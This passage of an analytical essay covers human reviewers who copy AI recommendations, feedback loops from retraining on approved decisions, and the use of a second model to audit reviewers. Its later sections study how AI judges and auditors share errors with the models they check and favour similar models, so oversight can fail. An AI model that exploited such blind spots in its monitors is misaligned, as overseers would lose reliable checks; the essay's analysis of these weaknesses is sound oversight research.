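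That is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence of what happened when the chatbot was wrong, because a few adopted errors would hardly change the notes as a whole. The doctors also had their own information from meeting their patients. A claims reviewer who has only the file has less information for checking the model's answer.

### Whether a score makes it worse

None of these experiments graded people on agreement. There are reasons to expect that doing so would increase copying, and a simple model by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, helps to explain them. They point out that judging a case takes effort and copying does not. A rational person will therefore copy an AI that is somewhat less accurate than they are, as long as the loss in accuracy costs them less than the effort would. In the notation used here, the person copies when:

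q ≥ p − (effort ÷ stakes)

The stakes are how much better off the person is after a right decision than after a wrong one. Suppose a right decision is worth $10 more to the insurer's expert than a wrong one, and judging a claim takes effort worth 50 cents. The expert is seven percentage points more accurate than the model, so judging the claim gains the expert 70 cents on average. This is more than the effort is worth, so the expert judges the claim.

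Now suppose the insurer also pays $2 for every match with the model. An expert who copies always collects the $2, while one who judges independently misses it on 12.4% of claims, losing an average of about 25 cents per claim. Judging independently now costs the expert 75 cents per claim in effort and lost bonuses, so copying pays better. A bonus worth only a fifth as much as getting the decision right is enough to make the insurer's best reviewer copy the model. If nobody tells the expert which decisions were right, the stakes may feel much lower than $10, and an even smaller bonus would be enough.

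This calculation extends Holstein and colleagues' model to a case they did not test. Their experiment tested extra pay for working out answers independently, rather than for agreeing with the AI. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify distorted pictures with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer, whether or not they had copied it. Another earned 3 pence for a right answer and 3 more if they had worked it out themselves. For a third group, the extra payment was 6 pence, but only on pictures where the AI had low confidence.

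People offered no bonus accepted the AI's answer without trying the picture themselves 51% of the time. The flat bonus cut that to 13%, and the targeted bonus to 20%. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 64.3% with no bonus, 63.2% with the flat one and 65.3% with the targeted one. But on pictures where people usually did better than the AI, the targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%.

Some people gamed the flat bonus by choosing to solve a picture and then entering the AI's answer anyway. Holstein and colleagues put this rate at 45%, compared with 17% without the bonus. Some of those matches were presumably honest, since people who work out the answer will often agree with the AI, but participants also wrote that they had done this for the money. The experiment shows that small payments can change how often people copy, which makes it plausible that paying for agreement would too.

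Paying for accuracy has had less consistent effects. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that it made people more likely to override AI advice and improved their accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that a bonus for accuracy neither significantly raised people's overall accuracy nor reduced their over-reliance on AI. Even in the 2026 study, payment did not undo the drop in people's willingness to say "I don't know" when they saw AI advice. That drop can also hide the model's errors, because a reviewer who would have admitted uncertainty, and perhaps sent the case to a colleague, gives the model's answer instead.

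One experiment suggests that monitoring how often people follow a model can make them follow it less. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people classified blurred pictures, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to switch to it. Everyone had a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half knew in advance that the caller would also review how often they had switched and compare it with the average.

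The people who expected this review switched 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. Almog thinks they worried about how relying on the AI would look. So an employer that only tracks agreement might see it fall. But Almog deliberately described the review in neutral terms, and nobody's pay depended on the switching rate. naviHealth's case managers, by contrast, knew which direction their employer wanted and had reason to fear for their jobs.

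No published experiment seems to pay or grade people for agreeing with a model, so the direct effect of an agreement score on reviewers remains untested. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), a human-resources specialist evaluated workers on an AI-assisted task for a second job offer, but was told to consider only how accurate the workers were likely to be. Researchers could test the effect directly and fairly easily by repeating this experiment, promising half of the participants a bonus for matching the AI, and counting how many of its wrong answers each group accepts.

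## When approved decisions become training labels

When a reviewer approves a wrong recommendation, the mistake can affect later cases too. Organisations often train the next version of a model on their own past decisions, because establishing the true answers would cost too much. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes a healthcare company that trains a model on all its doctors' diagnoses, good and bad, and then judges the model by how well it matches them.

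For the patient with the broken hip, the process might go like this:

1. The insurer's model recommends denying ten more days of rehabilitation because it gives no weight to the stairs.
2. A reviewer glances at the file and approves the denial.
3. The database stores the denial as the reviewer's decision.
4. The insurer trains its next model on the year's decisions, including this one.
5. The new model recommends denying the next patient who cannot climb their own stairs, and another reviewer sees that recommendation before judging the case.

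Training on approved decisions can lead to three faults. A copied error is a label that repeats the model's mistake, like the denial in this example. Selective labels arise when an organisation sees outcomes only for some people, usually those it accepted. A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because somebody acted on it, as when naviHealth's patients went home near the projected day because payment had stopped. These faults often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others.

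### Copied errors in numbers

Let e be the model's error rate (1 − q) and h the reviewers' unaided error rate (1 − p). Reviewers copy the model on a share d of cases, so the share of wrong labels is de + (1 − d)h. Cases also change over time, which adds new errors, n, in each round. If the next model learns the labels exactly, mistakes included, then:

next e = de + (1 − d)h + n

After many rounds the error rate settles at:

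e = h + n ÷ (1 − d)

At this level, reviewers remove as many errors in each round as the changing cases add. If the reviewers are as good as the insurer's expert, h is 3%. With n at 1%, the model's error rate settles at 4% if they never copy, 5% if they copy half the time and 13% if they copy 90% of the time. If they always copy, they correct nothing, and the error rate rises by one percentage point every round.

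The insurer doesn't know e. It can only measure how often the model disagrees with the reviewed labels:

measured error = (1 − d)(e + h − 2eh)

The measured error is the override rate, so the agreement score is one minus that rate. The table assumes that reviewers judged every claim for themselves until the insurer introduced an agreement score, and then copied the model's decision 90% of the time.

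| | Model's true error rate | Measured error | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the score | 4.0% | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| Just after, with the same model | 4.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| After 5 rounds of retraining | 7.7% | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| After 10 rounds | 9.9% | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Eventually | 13.0% | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The measured error falls by nine-tenths as soon as scoring begins, although the model hasn't changed, and then rises slowly. A manager might notice the rise by comparing each year with the first month of scoring, but a comparison with the years before scoring would show a large improvement. Meanwhile, the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 claims would rise from 30 to 120.

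These formulas assume that reviewers copy at random, that their own mistakes are independent of the model's, and that the insurer discards old labels whenever it retrains. A different formula applies when reviewers choose which recommendations to change. If they change a share r of wrong recommendations and a share s of right ones, the model's error rate settles at (s + n) ÷ (r + s). Reviewers who change 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones would hold the error rate at about 7%. If scoring reviewers by agreement reduced those shares to 10% and 1%, the error rate would settle at about 18%, while the overall override rate would fall from about 10% to under 3%.

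### Why copied errors persist

The most doubtful assumption is that the next model learns every mistake in its labels. A model learns from many similar cases, so it tends to reproduce the most common answer among them. If tired reviewers mislabel a random 3% of the patients who have stairs at home, the model will usually still learn the correct answer from the other 97%.

Copied errors are different because they fall on the same kind of case. If the old model is wrong about every patient with stairs and reviewers copy it 90% of the time, about 90% of the labels for these patients will be wrong, and the next model will learn the same bad rule. If reviewers copy it 40% of the time, about 42% of the labels will be wrong, and a model that follows the majority will learn the right rule. So moderate copying may do less harm than the formula predicts, but heavy copying can preserve a mistake indefinitely.

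Random errors can still do harm. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (2025) trained programs to find signs of epilepsy in brain recordings. Their performance dropped sharply once the number of randomly corrupted labels exceeded about 10% of the number of true spikes. Random corruption of 37% did more damage than the errors already in the human annotations, which often involved signals that resembled true spikes. The random errors included ordinary brain activity labelled as spikes, a mistake that a trained person would seldom make.

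### When retraining helps

Retraining on reviewed decisions can also improve a model. The insurer's original model is wrong on 10% of claims. If the insurer's reviewers copied half the recommendations, retraining would gradually lower the error rate to 5%, because the reviewers would correct more errors than changes in the claims added. If they copied 90%, the error rate would rise towards 13%.

Sühr and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. They compare the quality of a model's answers with the quality of the answers people give after seeing them. The next model will be better if people improve on the current model's answers and worse if they make them worse. The process stops when people no longer change the quality of the answers. There can be several stopping points, some much worse than others. A company that checks its model only against its own staff's decisions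 cannot tell whether the model is getting better or worse.

To see what people do in practice, the researchers gave 1,408 participants ten puzzles each. In each puzzle, participants had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with suggestions from models of varying quality. People improved on the suggestions from many of the models. Extrapolating from these results, the researchers estimated that with repeated retraining, solutions would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. Paying people for better answers had no detectable effect.

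The result is encouraging, but the puzzles were unusually easy to check. Anyone could add up the values to see whether their own answer beat the model's, yet some people still submitted a worse one. A claims reviewer can't use arithmetic to check whether a patient needs ten more days.

### Outcomes nobody sees

An organisation could avoid copied errors by training the model on what happened to people instead of what reviewers approved. But the insurer never sees how a patient would have recovered if it had paid for the ten days of care it refused.

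This changes what the model learns. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that a model trained on released defendants estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend given that a judge thought release was safe, rather than how likely a defendant is to reoffend in general. The model may then be badly wrong about the people whom judges always detain, because its training data contains no outcomes for anyone like them.

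*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* gives an extreme example, which can be pictured as a bank whose applicants would all repay their loans. Nine-tenths of the applicants belong to one group and a tenth to another. The bank starts with a model that slightly favours the smaller group, and it lends only to that group. When the bank retrains the model on these loans, all of which were repaid, the model favours the smaller group as strongly as its settings allow. The bank keeps refusing the other nine-tenths of applicants, who would also have repaid.

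The example uses a deliberately crude model with one adjustable number. A more flexible model might predict from the same data that everyone repays. That prediction is correct in this example but would be disastrous for a bank with many bad applicants. In either case, the bank could not detect the mistake from its repayment records.

The paper's remedy is to estimate a plausible range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying, and to train the model against the worst case within that range. In a simulated lending problem, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. The method depends on a sound range, and a bank that has always refused a group may have little basis for estimating one.

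De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with human decisions when experts nearly always agree. They tested this on the first referrals for 47,305 children to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. The method treats a decision not to investigate as the correct answer if staff would investigate that kind of call less than 5% of the time. It made little difference to overall performance on the real data, because few calls were that clear-cut. In a partly simulated version where more of the calls were clear-cut, it corrected serious errors on those that staff would confidently have screened out.

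The method assumes that experts who agree are right. That is reasonable when they judge independently, but scoring them by their agreement with a model could undermine that independence. Reviewers who all copy the same model will also agree closely with each other, and the method would then record the model's refusals as facts.

Developers have no standard way to handle the missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compared five ways to label Pennsylvania cases in which judges had denied bail, and considered whether each was legally legitimate. Better statistics alone won't settle how to label a person whom a court never released, because the answer depends partly on what courts may presume.

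### Predictions that come true because someone acted on them

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

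Suppose that under the old policy, which treated everyone, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing tumours survived six months. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% for slow-growing tumours but falls to 25% for fast-growing ones. Researchers often rate such models by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died. With equal numbers in the two groups, the model's AUC would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 because 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours had died.

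In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated what happens when a hospital retrains a model on such records. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, about 10% of which ended in death. In the simulation, if a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the doctor believed it, the patient received comfort care instead of treatment and died. The record then listed a death, so the model's prediction appeared correct.

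The researchers set the model's initial false alarm rate to 20% of survivors, then retrained it repeatedly on the altered records. When doctors always believed the model, the false alarm rate kept climbing. In one test the AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even as it classed more and more of them as dying. A regularly updated model performed better than one trained only on the earliest records when there was no feedback, but worse when there was.

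False alarms rose considerably more slowly when doctors doubted the model and followed it only some of the time. Retraining on only the latest year's data, which earlier research had recommended for keeping up with change, was among the worst choices because it discarded the records from before the model's launch.

Adam and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst-case simulation. In 1,000 stays, about 100 patients would die and 900 would survive, so a 20% false alarm rate means 180 false alarms. If doctors believed them all, recorded deaths would nearly triple in the first round, which any hospital would notice. An insurer that trains on approved decisions could have the same problem with far less warning. The label is the decision itself, so a reviewer who copies a wrong denial immediately creates a wrong label, even if no visible disaster follows.

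In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) extended the work to data on incomes and credit risk. Larger neural networks deteriorated faster because they could fit the false labels more closely. Frequent retraining did little extra harm when the researchers kept all the old data, but considerably more when they discarded it.

They also compared two ways of halving the number of false labels in the hospital data. One model raised false alarms for 20% of survivors, and people corrected a random half of those alarms. The other used a stricter cut-off that lowered the rate to 10%, and nobody corrected its false alarms. The first model deteriorated much less. The stricter cut-off removed only borderline mistakes, while the random corrections also fixed mistakes that the model had made confidently. An insurer that sends only uncertain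 cases to reviewers may therefore leave the most persistent errors in its training data.

### Warnings that prevent the outcome

Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and a nurse prevents it, the hospital's records show a prediction that did not come true. A new model trained on those records may learn to treat similar patients as low-risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated this effect and found that a model's measured performance fell substantially as treatment became more common and effective, although the model had not changed. A hospital that relied on that measurement might stop using a model that was saving lives.

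Simulations disagree about how much this harms retraining. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. In their main simulation, 5% of a model's correct warnings prevented a death. After one round of retraining, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74, and the share of survivors whom the model correctly rated as safe fell from 44% to 27%.

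That is a surprisingly large drop for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of it. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe. The researchers had set the model to catch 90% of deaths, which is very hard to do without many more false alarms when some of the patients who die appear healthy.

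*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller effect in a simulation based on a working system. That system, CHARTwatch, has been used since 2020 to predict which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. The team followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and reading patients' charts. Clinicians who agreed with an alert were more likely to act on it. The simulation that best matched the hospital assumed that about 10% of correct alerts prevented the outcome. In that simulation, each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the changes added up over time.

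The danger depends heavily on how often people act on a model's output and how much difference their actions make. One retraining seems unlikely to do much damage at a hospital like St. Michael's. The risk is greater for an insurer whose reviewers copy most recommendations, because every copied mistake produces a false label.

### Evidence from real systems

The CHARTwatch analysis used real alerts but simulated the retraining. No published study seems to have followed an organisation through several rounds of training on decisions its reviewers approved, so all the long-term figures come from formulas and simulations.

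The nearest real example concerns house prices. Adam and colleagues' 2022 paper cites an analysis by Nikhil Malik, which found that estimates published by the property website Zillow amplified pricing errors. When Zillow overestimated a house's value, the price tended to rise, and those prices can then become data for later estimates. This is evidence that the mechanism operates in a real market, though buyers and sellers are not reviewers and nobody grades them on agreeing with Zillow.

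Public services can also create the conditions for a loop unintentionally. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in Scotland. When researchers developed its fourth version, family doctors could see scores from the third and might have acted on them. Some people the old score flagged may have stayed out of hospital because of it, so their records would make them look less at risk than they were.

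### Breaking the loop

Comparing records from before and after a model's launch may reveal a problem. Adam and colleagues (2020) suggest checking whether the model suddenly appears to identify more of the recorded positive cases once people start using it. The insurer's equivalent would be the rise in agreement from 93.2% to 99.3% with the same model. This doesn't prove that reviewers are copying the model, since it may have drawn their attention to things they had missed, but it is a good reason to investigate.

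Cleaning up the labels afterwards is difficult. The 2022 paper tested three methods of finding false labels. All three beat chance on random errors in the income data, but none did on errors that a model had introduced into the credit data. The model's mistakes form a consistent pattern, so they look like genuine information.

A cruder approach worked better in both papers. The researchers discarded every new record in which the model had predicted the outcome that could become self-fulfilling. This removed many correct labels, but it also kept self-fulfilling mistakes out of the next training set. The insurer would have to exclude every new case in which the model recommended denial. The next model would then have few examples of justified denials apart from those in older records.

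Labels based on real outcomes reveal mistakes that reviewers have copied from the model, but they don't solve the problems of selective labels and self-fulfilling predictions. An insurer could address both by approving a small random sample of the claims it would otherwise deny and comparing those patients' recoveries with those of similar patients whose claims it denied. This would cost money, and the patients who were denied could fairly complain. Random decisions are even harder to defend in a hospital, where Adam and colleagues think doctors would lose trust in a model that gave different advice about two similar patients.

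A simpler remedy is to collect fresh blind labels by having reviewers judge a random sample of cases without seeing the model's answer. In the insurer's example, as the model deteriorated, its measured error would rise from 6.8% to 15.2% against blind labels, while it fell to 1.5% against approved decisions. Blind labels can be useful even when reviewers make mistakes, as the expert who supplies them in this example is wrong 3% of the time.

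*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how much new labels can change a conclusion. Under a dataset's original labels, AI assistance raised people's accuracy on 50 medical images from 60.4% to 65.3%. Independent radiologists then supplied new labels, which left 27 unambiguous images. On these, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%. The AI itself was right on 77.8%, the same as if it had always given the more common answer. With only 27 images, the AI's benefit under the new labels is uncertain, but the original labels had made it look much better established.

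An organisation can separate blind labels from model-assisted ones only if it recorded which were which. For each case, it would need to store the model's version and recommendation, and whether the reviewer saw the recommendation before deciding. Adam and colleagues (2022) propose asking clinicians for their opinion both before and just after they see a prediction. Because this takes time, they suggest doing it for a random fraction of patients.

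Some developers already keep such records. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) describes an image-recognition model whose developers record the source of its annotations, the model version that exposed each error, and every later revision. When the model and a label disagree, they review the case to decide which is wrong. Like discrepant analysis, this method misses cases where the model and the label are wrong in the same way. The developers also keep a fixed set of images out of training to check new versions.

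**Weighting by origin.** Once an organisation knows where its labels came from, it can give the blind ones more influence. If b is the share of the training weight that goes to blind labels, the model's error rate settles at:

e = h + n ÷ (1 − d(1 − b))

If reviewers copy 90% of the time, giving blind labels a tenth of the weight would lower the final error rate from 13% to 8.3%. Giving them half the weight would lower it to 4.8%, close to the 4% the insurer could achieve with no copying. The insurer could give them half the weight by reviewing only a tenth of its claims blind and counting each of those labels nine times, although the random mistakes in that small group would also count nine times.

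Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, tested a related idea by training two small language models to recognise when several reports repeated the same original observation and to count it only once. After eight repetitions, the trained models' estimates had drifted about 90% less than those of models without this training. The evidence was artificial and stated where each report came from. Insurers' databases seldom record where their labels came from, so an insurer would have to start doing so before it could use a method like this.

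### What EU law requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. If such a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible. They must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain. The article doesn't specify these measures, so blind labels, records of origin and outcome checks could all help a developer comply.

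The Act originally applied this duty to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It is best to check the current legal text before relying on these dates.

The phrase "continue to learn" plainly covers a system that updates itself while in use, but what else it covers is also unclear. A company that trains a separate model each year on its reviewers' approved decisions might argue that none of its models continues to learn, even though each one inherits the mistakes of the last.

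## When a second model audits the reviewers

The insurer could instead run a second-model audit, scoring reviewers by how often they match a different model, the auditor, rather than the model that makes the recommendations. Reviewers would still see the first model's recommendation, but copying it would no longer guarantee a match. Whether copying still helps a reviewer's score depends on how many of the first model's errors the auditor also makes.

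### When the ranking flips

Suppose the first model and the auditor are each wrong on 100 of the 1,000 claims. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 10 claims. They then disagree on 180 claims, 90 where only the first model is wrong and 90 where only the auditor is. A reviewer who copies every recommendation from the first model matches the auditor on the other 820 and scores 82%. A perfect reviewer matches the auditor whenever the auditor is right and scores 90%, so the audit correctly ranks the perfect reviewer higher.

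If the models instead share 60 errors, they disagree on only 80 claims, so the copier scores 92%. The audit now ranks the copier first, ahead of the perfect reviewer, who still scores 90% because the auditor is still wrong on 100 claims.

The copier outscores the perfect reviewer once the auditor shares more than half of the first model's 100 errors. The two reviewers give different answers only on the claims that the first model got wrong. On each of those, the perfect reviewer gains a mark over the copier if the auditor is right and loses one if the auditor made the same mistake as the first model. With 10 shared errors, the perfect reviewer gains 90 marks and loses 10. With 60, they gain 40 and lose 60.

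Real experts make some errors, which makes them easier for the copier to outscore. The insurer's expert, who judges 97% of claims correctly, would match the auditor on 87.6% of them if the expert's errors were unrelated to the auditor's. The copier scores higher than this expert once the two models share 39 errors.

With only 10 shared errors, though, the audit discourages copying. The expert would lose 5.6 points by copying every recommendation, whereas copying always raised their score when managers graded them against the recommendation. The insurer gets this improvement without paying for a panel.

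The two models can share errors even if the file is all they have in common. If both read a summary that leaves out the stairs, both will probably recommend denying the extra days. The problem is worse if the insurer trains the auditor on decisions its reviewers approved, because the auditor will learn the errors that reviewers copied from the first model.

### Counting the shared errors

An insurer that knows how accurate both models are can calculate the overlap from the number of times they disagree. For yes-or-no claims:

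shared errors = (first model's errors + auditor's errors − disagreements) ÷ 2

If two models make 100 errors each, 180 disagreements mean they share 10 errors, and 80 disagreements mean they share 60. The number of disagreements alone is not enough to work out how many errors they share. Two models that disagree on 20 claims might each be wrong on 10 and share no errors, or each be wrong on 100 and share 90.

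Researchers measure the overlap in several other ways, and the results are easy to confuse. One is the error correlation. Mark each of a model's answers 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, do the same for the other model, and correlate the two lists. Unrelated errors give 0 and identical errors give 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how to turn the correlation, ρ, into a share of cases that both models get wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates:

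shared error rate = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

They apply the formula to false claims that two models both accept, but it holds for any kind of error. When both models are wrong 10% of the time, the shared error rate is 1% plus 9% times ρ, the correlation between their errors, so the copier outscores the perfect reviewer when ρ exceeds 0.44.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a statistic called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option a probability. CAPA starts from the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer according to those probabilities. It then uses the kappa formula to correct for the agreement expected by chance, which is how often two unrelated models as accurate as these two would agree if they spread their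 remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so it is not a share of errors.

A third statistic measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions they both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) use it in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. It cannot show how many errors two models share on yes-or-no claims, because two wrong answers to such a claim are always the same, so the figure would be 100% for any pair.

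In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) distinguish that figure from joint failure, which is how often both models are wrong when at least one is. The table gives each statistic for the insurer's two models.

| Statistic | 10 shared errors | 50 shared errors | 60 shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the first model's errors that the auditor also makes | 10% | 50% | 60% |
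| Error correlation (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| CAPA, if each model gives one definite answer (Goel and colleagues) | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Both wrong, when at least one is (Tieman and Markou) | 5% | 33% | 43% |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong (Kim and colleagues) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two equally accurate models with a joint failure rate of 40% would share about 57% of their errors. That is above the halfway mark, so the copier would come out ahead. A manager who read only the 40% figure might think the models were safely below that mark.

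### How often models share errors

Kim and colleagues studied two large public collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In the other, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. This matters when an insurer's reviewers choose between five, ten and twenty days of care, because a reviewer who copies a model's wrong answer gets credit only if the auditing model chose the same one.

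Models from the same company had more errors in common. Pairs of accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. An organisation that bought one to make recommendations and the other to audit them would in effect have been using a single model.

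Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both test sets, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

They also showed that this overlap can reverse a ranking. Nine models graded the free-text answers of 39 others without an answer key. One of the nine, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, graded with a key, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. The judges were grading models, but a reviewer who copies one of the graded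 models would submit the same answers.

The models in both 2025 papers are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies. Each model picked the better of two responses in 400 pairs with a known answer. They were right about 92% of the time. When one was wrong, another was wrong too 64% of the time, nearly eight times the rate expected if their errors were unrelated.

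When there are only two options, two models that are both wrong must have given the same wrong answer, so the 64% can be compared directly with the tipping point of half. If one of these models made recommendations and another audited the reviewers, a reviewer who copied every recommendation would score about 94% and a perfect reviewer 92%. On 300 pairs from a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the overlap was 72%.

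These figures are rough, since each model made only about 30 errors on the first dataset. Mistakes in the answer key may also have inflated them. If the key were wrong on 3% of the pairs, good models would all appear wrong on those pairs, which would account for more than a third of their errors. Shared difficulty also explains some of the correlation. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was for other leading models, the average error correlation among the leading models they tested fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. But whatever the reason, an auditor that fails on the same hard claims as the first model doesn't help on those claims.

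Adding more auditors doesn't solve the problem, because models can fail on the same items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been unrelated, fewer than one such item would have been expected. In about half of those mistakes, the models labelled something a contradiction when it was not. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, though they may have given different wrong answers.

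Other evidence suggests that models often make different errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited translations by four models from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of 150 passages with at least one major error, 132 had major errors in only one of the translations judged, and none had them in all four. A second translator would have been a useful check there. However, the audit covered only translations with a high "drift" score. This excluded more than half of the translations of those 150 passages, which may have contained more shared errors. The result also may not carry over to claims decisions, which can be wrong in only one way, while a free translation can be wrong in many.

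### Choosing an auditor that fails differently

Choosing an auditor from a different company, the obvious precaution, made almost no difference in Hossain and colleagues' first dataset. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models.

Gorbett and colleagues tested the same precaution on 15 openly available models from five families. They mostly read each model's verdict with a simple classifier trained on its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If the insurer's two models had these correlations, their shared errors would fall from about 42 to 33, enough for the expert to score higher than the copier again. But this assumes that the new auditor is as accurate as the old one. In the experiment, the share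 of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family was a poor guide to how often a particular pair would accept the same false claims. An insurer would do better to measure this for the pair it intends to use.

Tieman and Markou propose a way to compare candidate auditors before anyone has labelled cases. They collected 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' responses compressed together in a single file. Responses with a similar structure compress well together. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they found that pairs with less similar responses shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of about −0.22, so the method could help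 an insurer choose which auditors to test but could not replace the test. Adding a measure of how much the responses differed in meaning did not improve the prediction.

None of this helps if both models lack the same information. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of eight designs for AI judges of medical notes. The judges were good at spotting altered or added facts, but could barely tell an intact note from one with a fact removed. Replacing one of those judges with another would not have revealed the missing fact. Giving the auditor the original file instead of the first model's summary at least removes one cause of shared omissions.

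### A much stronger auditor

All this assumes that the two models are of similar quality. Shared errors cannot outnumber the auditor's own errors, so an auditor that makes fewer than half as many errors as the first model can never rank a copier above a perfect reviewer. If the auditor is wrong on only 10 claims, the copier scores between 89% and 91%, depending on how much the errors overlap, and the perfect reviewer scores 99%. The auditor must be wrong on fewer than 35 claims for the insurer's expert to be certain of beating the copier.

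Hossain and colleagues' data also offer some support. On the first dataset, the small open models were right 66% of the time and the leading models 89%, and the error correlation between the two groups was only 0.07. With these averages, the formula implies that a leading model would share about one in seven of a small model's errors. On the safety dataset, the leading models' advantage shrank to 68% against 65%, and the same calculation gives about 43%, which is uncomfortably close to half. The auditor therefore has to be much stronger on the task in question, which a good general reputation doesn't establish.

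The auditor also has to be more accurate than the people it grades. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks a correct answer wrong. An expert who is better than the auditor will lose marks in the same way.

An insurer with a 99% accurate auditor would have good reason to use it to make the recommendations instead. It would then need a new auditor, and the best candidates would probably be models of about the same strength, which share the most errors. Keeping the stronger model as the auditor makes more sense if it is too slow or expensive to run on every claim and the insurer uses it only on a sample.

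To show that shared errors are negligible, an organisation has to look for them in cases where both models agree. Suppose the insurer's panel judges 200 randomly chosen claims on which the first model and the auditor gave the same answer, without seeing that answer. The panel should find about 2 mistakes if the models share 10 errors in 1,000 claims, and about 13 if they share 60. This test would take the panel a few days and would distinguish a useful auditor from a misleading one, but the insurer would have to repeat it whenever either model changed.

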